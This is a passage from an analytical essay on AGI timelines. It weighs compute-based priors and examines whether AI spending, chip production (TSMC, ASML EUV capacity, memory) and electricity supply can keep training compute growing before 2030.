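Giving each OOM equal weight is a choice, and the main alternatives lead to different forecasts. Spreading the probability evenly over FLOP is easy to reject because, between 10²⁹ and 10⁴¹, it would put 90% of the weight on the last tenfold increase. That implies near certainty that AGI needs almost as much compute as evolution did. Davidson counts research inputs in percentage increases because he is unsure of the order of magnitude itself. Situational Awareness adds that AI performance has followed a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute, so there is no obvious reason to give one tenfold increase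 more weight than another.

These are good reasons for counting in OOMs, but they don't show that every OOM deserves equal weight. Davidson gives a reason for the density to start low and rise. AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good memory, planning and learning from few examples, and early success is unlikely if all of them are needed. When he models AGI as a set of independent achievements, the chance of success starts very low, rises for a few decades and then slowly declines. His model uses calendar years, but the same reasoning applies to OOMs and favours a shape like Example B's.

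The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 for putting more probability on smaller amounts of compute. In his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what developers could have built with them by the end of 2020. His ideas include a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of games, and a huge language model that breaks problems down and hands the pieces to copies of itself.

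Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that something of this kind would be transformative AI. Cotra's median of about 10³⁵ FLOP amounts to a 50% chance. Kokotajlo estimated that someone who puts the chance at 80% should expect transformative AI in about 2040 instead of 2050.

Kokotajlo's thought experiment is less helpful for judging whether AGI will arrive by 2030. The ideas he describes use 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP. In Examples A and B, developers have about 10³³ FLOP at the start of 2030, and reach 10³⁴ in 2034 and 10³⁵ in 2038. Someone could agree with him completely and still expect AGI after the slowdown. To give AGI good odds before 2030, a forecaster needs a reason to think that much less than a trillionfold increase would be enough.

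### Where the range ends

The ends of Shulman's range come from weak biological estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that figures for the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers measure and how. It adds that forecasters have assumed, but not shown, that matching the brain's compute would produce AGI. Epoch AI also finds models of this kind hard to test.

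The upper end of 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on evolution, may be far too high. Kokotajlo suggests that engineers could improve on evolution by starting with large-brained land animals instead of the earliest creatures, making big brains easy to sustain, and breeding directly for intelligence. He thinks a millionfold reduction in compute is plausible. In that case, only six of Example A's 12 OOMs remain, and the chance of AGI by 2030 doubles to 67%.

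Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute that would be enough to train a large model to emulate human reasoning, rather than starting from biology. This is an upper bound because developers may find a method that needs less compute, so the model moves every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP, counted in OOMs. An estimate of 10³², for example, becomes 10³⁰. Such a correction is sensible, but its size is a judgement, and in Example A a shift of two OOMs changes the probability by 17 percentage points.

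The lower end of the estimates for AGI's compute requirement could reverse the argument. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a central figure of 10^36.5 FLOP for AGI, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ based on Cotra's report. If those units match the ones used here, developers reach the bottom of the range just as growth slows. The range expresses uncertainty about one input to a simulation, so 10³³ is hardly a firm minimum. If it were, AGI would have no chance of arriving before 2030, and the annual chance would rise that year instead of falling. So the argument clearly needs a fair amount of probability on the next few OOMs, which the speed of growth can't justify.

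### What the failures so far imply

Developers have covered about the first eight OOMs of Davidson's range, which begins at 10²¹ FLOP, without building AGI. If every OOM started with equal weight, ruling out those eight raises the probability of each remaining OOM from 5% to 8.3%. (This leaves out the fifth of the probability that Davidson reserves for amounts beyond 10⁴¹ FLOP.) Starting the range from an insect brain or from two weeks of a human brain gives the same forecast today, because the OOMs near the bottom have been ruled out in either case.

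Under this rule, each failure makes the next OOM more likely to succeed. This will seem backwards to many people, because repeated failure normally suggests that a task is hard. In his main method, Davidson instead treats each small increase in compute as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and lowers his estimate of that chance after every failure.

In one version he assumes a 50% chance that AGI arrives between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. The chance of covering the first n OOMs without AGI is then 20/(20 + n), a formula that reproduces his published figures. After eight OOMs without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next four is 1 − 28/32, or 12.5%, compared with 33% under equal weights.

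Which rule is right depends on how confident the forecaster is about the upper end. If evolution's compute would almost certainly be enough, each failure must make the remaining OOMs more likely. Davidson says his trial-based method handles end-points like this badly, and he recommends the equal-weight model to people who believe in such an end-point. Without that belief, the failures are evidence that AGI is hard, and some are fairly strong evidence. Davidson considered the hypothesis that developers would have even odds of success by 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in its first 30 years, and GPT-4 used about 20 times as much without reaching AGI.

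The next table applies the growth rates from Example A to each of these starting points.

| Starting distribution | AGI by 2030 | Annual chance in 2029 | Annual chance in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, 6 OOMs left | 67% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Equal weight, 12 OOMs left | 33% | 11% | 3.1% |
| Equal weight, 18 OOMs left | 22% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Equal weight on 12 OOMs, 20% reserved for more | 27% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
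| Trials, with even odds by 10⁴¹ FLOP | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

The annual chance in 2029 varies tenfold between the rows, while the drop in 2030 is between 2.7-fold and 4-fold in every row. The argument is therefore a much better guide to the drop than to the chance of AGI before it. Someone who starts at 3% a year can accept every premise and still think AGI will probably not arrive this decade.

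Better evidence about the level has to come from AI systems themselves. Davidson left this evidence out because he wanted to know what a person should believe knowing only about the inputs and the lack of success. Shulman added it as his last step, and thought the rapid progress of language models supported a high chance of AGI during the scale-up.

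## Whether the money can keep growing

Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from bigger budgets rather than cheaper hardware. So growth could slow a great deal, even if chip design keeps improving as before, if nobody will pay several times as much for the next system.

### Nesov's cost arithmetic

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov takes one leading training system from each generation, multiplies its number of Nvidia chips by the speed of each chip, and estimates what the whole site costs, including buildings, power supply and networking.

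| Year | Chips in the system | Operations per second | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, projected | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030, projected | – | – | $770 billion |

Nesov calculates that computing power grows 3.55x a year from the 2022 and 2026 systems, but he compares costs only between the 2024 and 2026 systems. Those costs rise from roughly $4.5 billion to $25 billion, or 2.35x a year. The rest of the growth comes from better price-performance, as the cost of 10¹⁵ operations a second falls from about $45,000 in 2024 to about $22,000 in 2026, an improvement of 1.42x a year. Together they give 2.35 × 1.42 = 3.3x a year, which matches the growth in computing power between those two systems. In orders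 of magnitude, spending supplies 0.37 of the 0.52 gained each year, or about 70%.

The projections assume that the cost of a system keeps growing 2.35x a year. Nesov calls $140 billion for one system in 2028 borderline plausible. He thinks $770 billion in 2030 probably can't happen unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then. If budgets level off after the 2028 system, training compute can grow only as price-performance improves, so he expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take until about 2050.

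80,000 Hours estimates that a leading cluster in 2028 would cost about $60 billion, less than half Nesov's figure. But its cluster is also smaller, able to support a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP compared with Nesov's 5 × 10²⁸, so the two estimates differ by less than 10% per unit of compute. The training run itself would cost only about $6 billion, because it uses the cluster for a few months and the owner can then use the hardware for other work.

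### How high budgets could go

Aschenbrenner's range for the largest clusters of 2030, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, makes little difference to the date of the slowdown. On Nesov's path, the cost of one system passes $100 billion between 2027 and 2028 and $1 trillion in 2030. Because that cost grows 2.35x a year, a tenfold increase in what investors will spend delays the slowdown by only 2.7 years.

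Ceilings based on past megaprojects, such as Cotra's 1% of the largest economy's GDP, have not held up well. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, puts capital spending on AI in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion, which is about 3% of American GDP. The comparison is loose because Cotra's ceiling was for one project, while the $1 trillion covers many companies' data centres around the world. Still, investors have spent well beyond what the Apollo programme would have suggested.

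The purchase price also overstates what an AI company has to pay each year, because the company rents much of its hardware from others. Dylan Patel gives a typical rent of $10–15 million a year per megawatt, for servers and networking that cost $40–50 million. At that ratio, a $770 billion system would rent for about $200 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. If that triples, it could cover the rent, though not the company's other costs. Nesov's 2030 system now looks much less far-fetched than it did when he wrote in May 2025.

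Rents would rise above that level if everyone tried this at once. SpaceX, which has spare computing power, has been able to charge AI companies $25–40 million a megawatt. When hardware is scarce, part of any extra spending raises prices instead of adding compute.

### What training systems cost in 2026

According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic pretrained Mythos, one of its strongest models, for about two months on less than 200 megawatts of hardware. At Patel's prices, the servers and networking would cost at most $8–10 billion. Nesov's 2026 system costs $22–28 billion, and although that figure also includes buildings and power supply, they explain only part of the difference. On Nesov's path, a system the size of Mythos's would come in about 2025.

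Anthropic could have afforded a bigger training system. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI each to have more than five gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about two at the start of the year. Servers and networking for five gigawatts cost $200–250 billion, roughly the cost of a single training system in late 2028 on Nesov's trend. But the companies use about half of this capacity for research experiments, 40% for serving customers, and only 10% for developing the models they release.

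So total spending has run ahead of Nesov's path while the largest training runs have fallen behind it. Each company will have at least 25 times as much power as the Mythos run used, so training runs could in principle keep growing for a while after budgets level off. The obstacles are technical. Dylan Patel says it is hard to coordinate several sites on one run, and that giving a model more practice problems doesn't always make it better.

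### Whether revenue can lift the ceiling

Todd argues against any fixed ceiling on spending because AI revenue can fund further growth. 80,000 Hours finds that frontier AI companies' revenue, now about $100 billion a year, grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at a rate of 5.5x a year in the first nine months of 2026. If it slightly more than triples each year from here, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030. At the 2026 rate, that would take about two and a half years.

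AI revenue of $10 trillion would be just under a tenth of world GDP, and another tenfold increase would bring it close to the whole. The revenue trend therefore has its own limit, which it would reach not long after 2030. Todd thinks AI earning that much would probably be close to AGI, and he expects revenue growth to slow if capabilities stop improving.

Company accounts support his estimate of current revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic, a combined annual rate of about $108 billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

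Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which would still multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year. The two companies' combined revenue rose about 48% in the third quarter, more than the 32% a quarter needed to triple every year.

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. According to the report, this was partly because the company's latest model was poorly received.

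OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, which exceeded its revenue. Dylan Patel had thought the company might become profitable that quarter. Forlini adds that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting the amount and the valuation.

This is weak evidence that AI revenue as a whole has stopped growing. Two months is a short time, and some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Google or Anthropic. Annualised revenue is also an unreliable measure. In October OpenAI reported a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). If OpenAI stays at $50 billion for a year and Anthropic's revenue quadruples, which is slower than its third-quarter pace, combined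 revenue will still triple.

OpenAI's troubles show how quickly one company's access to money can change. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover nearly three years of losses at the 2026 rate but not the price of Nesov's 2028 system. Investors have been much more willing to fund Anthropic, whose stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

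### Who is paying for the build-out

Big technology companies have paid for much of the hardware so far. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending was unrelated to AI, as about a third of Amazon's went to businesses other than its cloud division. Three of the four companies have raised their 2026 spending plans since January, and Microsoft's plan is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

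| Company | 2026 spending, as of January | 2026 spending, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have promised to spend more in 2027 but have not given figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together, about 37% more than in 2026, which is less than half the current rate of increase. Dylan Patel, who counts the whole industry, expects spending roughly to double to $2 trillion. Both forecasts are below the 2.35x a year in Nesov's trend, so the largest systems can stay on that trend only by taking a growing share of total spending.

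The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

After the October results, shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13%, partly because its search business had slowed, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

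The companies are increasingly borrowing to fund such plans. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had issued about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 by early August, according to *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026). That was nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, and Alphabet had also paused share buybacks and issued nearly $50 billion of new shares, according to CFi.CN's *AI热潮下科技巨头狂借债近2000亿美元* (2026). Buyers still wanted far more of the bonds than the companies were selling.

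*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that borrowing across the whole build-out in 2026 passed $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total. The Federal Reserve counts another $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that the companies' balance sheets don't show as debt.

Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his firm's model puts capital spending at about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion coming from cash and $5 trillion from debt. On those figures, borrowing has to average well over $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2029. He expects this to push up interest rates for everyone, including home buyers, banks and heavily indebted governments. Meta recently borrowed at 5–6%, and he guesses it would happily pay 8% because the returns on computing power are so high. He expects political resistance to these higher rates to slow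 the build-out.

Even this forecast implies that spending growth will slow before 2030. Dylan Patel expects spending of a little over $1 trillion in 2026, about $2 trillion in 2027 and $3–4 trillion in 2028. Subtracting these from his $11 trillion total leaves $4–5 trillion for 2024, 2025 and 2029 together. The four big companies alone spent about $250 billion in 2024 and more in 2025, which leaves at most $4.5 trillion for 2029. Spending would then grow by no more than half that year, and may not grow at all. This is a rough check because his yearly figures don't all cover the same things, but his total seems to leave little room for spending to double again.

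### What the premise needs

Premise 3 requires only that spending can't keep multiplying unless AI is already transformative. The argument would still hold if AI companies went on spending a trillion dollars a year indefinitely.

The size of the world economy limits how long capital spending on AI can keep growing rapidly. That spending is now about 1% of world GDP. It would reach 10% in 2.7 years if it grew 2.35x a year, or in 3.3 years if it doubled each year. After that, it could keep multiplying for long only if the economy also started growing far faster, and AI that caused such growth would already be transformative.

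AI might still earn several trillion dollars a year without being AGI. It could automate most programming and routine office work but remain poor at long projects with unclear goals. Revenue on that scale could keep budgets growing into the early 2030s, so the slowdown would come a few years later than Nesov expects. The slowdown could also come earlier, if OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is the start of an industry-wide stall. Existing contracts would then make it less severe, since Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

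Neither possibility moves the date very far. Another ten years of growth at 2.35x would multiply budgets about 5,000-fold.

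## Whether chips and electricity can keep growing

AI companies can install only as many chips as factories make, and run only as many as they can power, however much money they raise. These limits mattered little when AI was a small customer of the chip and electricity industries. AI is now a very large customer of both, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that chip supply is the tighter limit.

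### How fast compute is growing now

Estimates of growth in training compute agree fairly well. Epoch AI puts it at 5x a year, and its *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind that covers notable models since 2010, gives a range of 4–5x.

Estimates of how fast the compute stock grows differ more. 80,000 Hours uses 3x a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projects 2.25x. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, finds that growth has slowed from 3.4x to about 2.2x.

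| What grows | Source | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | Epoch AI, *Trends in AI* | 5x |
| Training compute, notable models since 2010 | Epoch AI, 2025 report | 4–5x |
| Compute stock since 2022 | Epoch AI, *Trends in AI* | 3.3x |
| Compute stock | 80,000 Hours | 3x |
| Compute stock, leading AI chips | Epoch AI, 2025 report | 2.3x |
| Compute stock, forecast to the end of 2027 | AI 2027 | 2.25x |
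| Electrical power of AI data centres | Europe 2031 | 2.2x |

Part of the disagreement is about units. Europe 2031 measures compute by the power the chips draw, in gigawatts, and links its slowdown to data on power. New chips do more work per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than power. If work per watt rises by 30% a year, 2.2x annual growth in power means about 2.9x growth in capacity, which is close to the 3x that 80,000 Hours uses.

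The 2.3x and 2.25x figures both measure computing capacity, so units don't explain why they are much lower than Epoch AI's newer estimate. Both date from 2025, before the surge in spending that year and the next had fully shown up in the data.

### Epoch AI's two feasibility studies

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. Few technologies have grown so fast. Mobile phone adoption peaked at 2x a year in the 1980s, and genome sequencing grew 3.3x a year between 2008 and 2015. The study considered limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in computation. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity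 was the tightest limit.

The 2025 report projects that the largest runs will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Such a run would draw about 10 GW, probably spread over several sites, and the hardware would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI found no technical obstacle that looked insurmountable and named investment as the largest uncertainty. The 2024 study's figure was twice as high, but it estimated how large a run could be, while the 2025 report extended the existing trend. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI had become more pessimistic.

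The 2025 report's growth rates for training compute and installed AI capacity can't both last much beyond 2030. At the time, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it ran. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and installed capacity only 2.3x, that share nearly doubles every year and passes 70% after five years. If capacity grows 3.3x a year, the share reaches only 12%. So whether training can stay on trend until 2030 depends heavily on how many chips the industry can make.

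### How AI chips outgrew the chip industry

Production of AI chips has grown much faster than production of advanced chips overall, because AI has taken over factory capacity that used to serve phones and personal computers. If factories make 20% more advanced chips this year than last, and AI's share of them rises from a quarter to a half, they make 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 times as many AI chips. Once AI's share stops rising, AI chip production grows only as fast as total production, which is 20% a year in this example.

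Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. AI chips already use about half of its most advanced capacity, so their production can double only once more within that capacity. After that, as 80,000 Hours points out, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds and equips new factories.

AI has even less room to grow on N3, the TSMC process that all the main families of AI chip are moving to. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Taking the remaining 14% in 2027 would increase AI's supply by only about a sixth. TSMC's next process, N2, makes only phone chips so far, so AI companies will be able to take over capacity there too, but not indefinitely.

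### Todd's 50% a year

The factories in turn need lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a stencil. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines in volume. The machines cost $300–400 million each.

Todd thinks that from 2029, even with ASML working at full capacity, it might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year. If chips also get 30% better each year, the total computing power of newly made chips grows 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56x a year. 80,000 Hours rounds this to 50% growth and compares it with recent growth of 3x to 5x.

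The 50% growth rate applies to annual production, and growth in the total stock of chips would take several years to slow to that rate. The world had about 30 GW of AI compute at the start of 2026. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects it to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. If each year's chips do 30% more work per watt than the last, the stock's computing capacity would still grow to nearly 1.9 times its size during 2029.

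### Where the 20% comes from

Todd attributes the 20% to an earlier interview with Dylan Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, and adds that it agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. Patel's reasoning in the interview starts from the number of times a wafer has to go through an EUV machine.

One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. Each wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million in total, and memory and supporting chips raise that to roughly 2 million. An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. About three and a half machines are therefore enough for a gigawatt of AI chips each year.

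Chip manufacturers have 250–300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. If output rises steadily between those dates, the number of machines in use grows about 18% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, so Todd's figure of 20% is a fair rounding.

Seven hundred EUV machines could make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made no other chips. Patel's forecast of 90–100 GW for 2029 therefore implies that AI will use somewhat more than half of all EUV capacity that year. By the same arithmetic, the 30 GW added in 2026 uses only about a third of the machines, so AI's share could almost triple, which is more than Todd's one doubling.

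### What ASML has said since

ASML has raised its plans since March. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. If the increases compound, capacity would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was saying that the company's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

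These plans raise Todd's 20% only a little, because each year's new machines join a large number already in use. If ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028, manufacturers will have about 535 by the end of that year. The table shows what different levels of production would mean for 2029, assuming AI's share of the machines stays the same and chips improve by 30%.

| Machines ASML makes in 2029 | Growth in machines in use | Growth in computing power made per year |
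|---|---|---|
| 110, no increase on 2028 | 21% | 1.57x |
| 143, a further 30% increase | 27% | 1.65x |
| 220, twice as many as in 2028 | 41% | 1.83x |
| 700, about 11 times as many as in 2026 | 131% | 3x |

Patel acknowledges that counting machines leaves out improvements in each machine. He says their capabilities have more than doubled while their price has risen from $150 million to a projected $400 million. But even if every machine from 2026 onward did the work of two older ones, and ASML made 110 in 2029, EUV capacity would grow only 28% that year. Todd's 50% could reasonably be 65% or 80%. Raising it to 200%, which is equivalent to 3x growth, would require a far larger expansion than ASML has proposed.

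### Factories and memory

TSMC is short of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand, and this now limits chip production more than lithography does. Dylan Patel expects lithography to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some manufacturing steps to other factories. They think it will keep falling short of demand for about two years. Patel says that when Google asked for more chips, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

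Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Each bit takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much in the latest version. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They have started again, but Patel expects no significant new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Memory accounts for about 30% of the big technology companies' capital spending.

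Manufacturers could shift some memory production from phones and computers to AI, but this would meet only part of AI's demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's memory output. That is nearly 80% of the bits that AI needs in high-bandwidth memory in 2026. But high-bandwidth memory takes three times the wafer area per bit, so the freed capacity could supply only about a quarter of what AI needs. Sales are forecast to fall by 10–15%, which would free even less.

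Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was the main bottleneck a few years ago, but the shortage is now easing. Other companies, including Amkor and Intel, can do it, and new packaging lines are much simpler to build than chip factories. The memory shortage may also ease once the new factories open. Memory makers also hope to stack memory cells vertically by around 2030, which would produce many more bits per EUV pass and leave more EUV machines free to make processors.

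Except for ASML's statements, much of this evidence comes from one firm. Chiam and colleagues work with Dylan Patel at SemiAnalysis, and Europe 2031 bases its EUV ceiling on his estimate. It assumes that half of all EUV capacity goes to AI, which would allow 390–430 GW of new compute between 2026 and 2031. An error in Patel's figures for wafers or passes per gigawatt would affect both Todd's forecast and Europe 2031's.

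### Whether money can produce more chips

Todd counters his own argument by saying that TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years and could invest far more if AI were earning trillions. There is a clear incentive to do so. In the later Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of factory investment buys the capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips from that factory bring in about $1.5 trillion over five years.

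His revenue figure is probably too high, since Dylan Patel put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Much of the money also has to pay for data centres, electricity and research. But even if only a tenth of the revenue were left for more factories, it would cover the original investment more than ten times over.

More spending by TSMC alone would not help much after 2028, because new factories need EUV machines from ASML. ASML could use more money to expand production, but its long supply chain would have to expand too. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML's suppliers and their own suppliers number more than ten thousand. Many have lived through booms that ended badly, so they tend to plan for less growth than their customers ask for.

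Dylan Patel thinks $10 billion would persuade Zeiss to expand much faster, but that someone would have to make similar offers throughout the supply chain. He doesn't expect those offers in 2026, 2027 or 2028. He still forecasts about 100 EUV machines for 2030, which now looks low compared with ASML's plans.

The suppliers do respond to demand, but slowly. According to Patel, Zeiss doubted in the spring that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but had accepted the figure by the later interview. Digital Watch's *ASML predicts strong growth driven by AI demand* reported that ASML expected annual revenue of €44–60 billion by 2030. ASML now expects €44–45 billion in 2026, which would reach the bottom of that range four years early. It can also pay for expansion, as its quarterly profit has risen from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML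 posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

Time may limit growth in chip production more than money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and Dylan Patel says a new factory takes two to three. ASML also has to take each finished chipmaking machine apart, fly it to the customer, rebuild it and test it, which takes many months. Chipmakers and their suppliers would therefore have to commit by about the end of 2027 to most of the projects that could raise output in 2030.

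#### Chips made without the newest machines

AI companies could turn to older factories, which don't need EUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a return to 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, might add 50–100 GW. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform worse than their raw speed suggests. Large models run across many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although their raw speed is only two or three times higher.

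China is another possible source of AI compute. Dylan Patel expects it to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to make many. He thinks it could still add 50 GW of AI compute in 2029, partly with imported chips, which would be worth about 20 GW of American chips. That would be only about a fifth of what he expects the world to add that year.

### Electricity

80,000 Hours estimates that AI will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that share to 40% or more. Todd considers this possible, but it would require a great many new power plants, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them.

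The 4% estimate may already be too low. The US has about 1,230 GW of generating capacity and should have about 1,390 GW by 2028, 4% of which is 56 GW. RAND projects 117 GW for AI, or 8.4%, while other forecasts that Todd cites range from 3.5% to 5%. Dylan Patel's more recent figures imply that AI chips will draw about 180 GW worldwide by the end of 2028. If 70% of that is in the US, as with the capacity companies are adding now, American AI chips would draw 126 GW, or 9% of the country's capacity. Cooling and transmission losses would add 20–30% to that draw.

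Todd's tenfold increase is much less likely, because nobody could make enough chips. It would take the US alone from 56 GW to 560 GW. On Patel's forecast, the whole world would have about 375 GW of AI compute at the end of 2030, if it adds another 100 GW that year. The chip shortage would keep demand for electricity well below the level that worries Todd.

American power companies would still have to build much faster than they do now. If 70% of the chips Patel expects in 2029 went to the US, those chips would need roughly 80 GW of new supply that year, including cooling and losses. Todd uses a projection in which the US adds about 40 GW a year for all purposes.

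#### Why power may be easier to expand than chips

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so buyers can afford expensive ways of generating it. Todd thinks they could pay two or three times the current price. In the March Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dylan Patel estimated that doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of an Nvidia H100 chip from $1.40 to $1.50. The cheapest new gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and AI companies could pay $3,500 without raising their total costs much.

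Only three companies make the large turbines for those plants, and some parts have waiting lists that extend past 2030. But Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. Some adapt aircraft or ship engines, and others make fuel cells. He expects about half the capacity that companies add by the end of the decade to supply data centres directly, bypassing the public grid.

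The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because it is built to meet demand on the hottest days. Patel thinks data centres could use another 20% of the grid's capacity, or about 200 GW, if batteries or backup plants covered those peaks. He concedes that the necessary changes to regulation would not be easy.

Workers may be harder to find than generators. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2 GW data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The US has about 800,000 electricians. Builders can need fewer workers on site if factories, many of them in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with cooling and wiring in place. Patel expects this to work, though he also expects electricians' wages to double or triple.

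These replies are persuasive about the total supply of power, but less so about a single 10 GW training run, which would need more power than all but the largest plants can generate. Very large sites also take a long time to build. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, but Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, designed for more than 1.5 GW, will take four or five years. To carry out the largest runs on schedule, developers will probably have to spread them across several sites.

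### Local opposition

A town can refuse to allow a data centre, however much its developer is willing to pay for electricity. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 measures, across 10 states, that would restrict construction in various ways.

In March, Dylan Patel thought builders could avoid most permit trouble by going to places like rural Texas. In the later Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he named Texas among the states where resistance was growing. He mentioned moratoriums there, a ban in New York and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. He expects such measures to reduce supply and raise costs.

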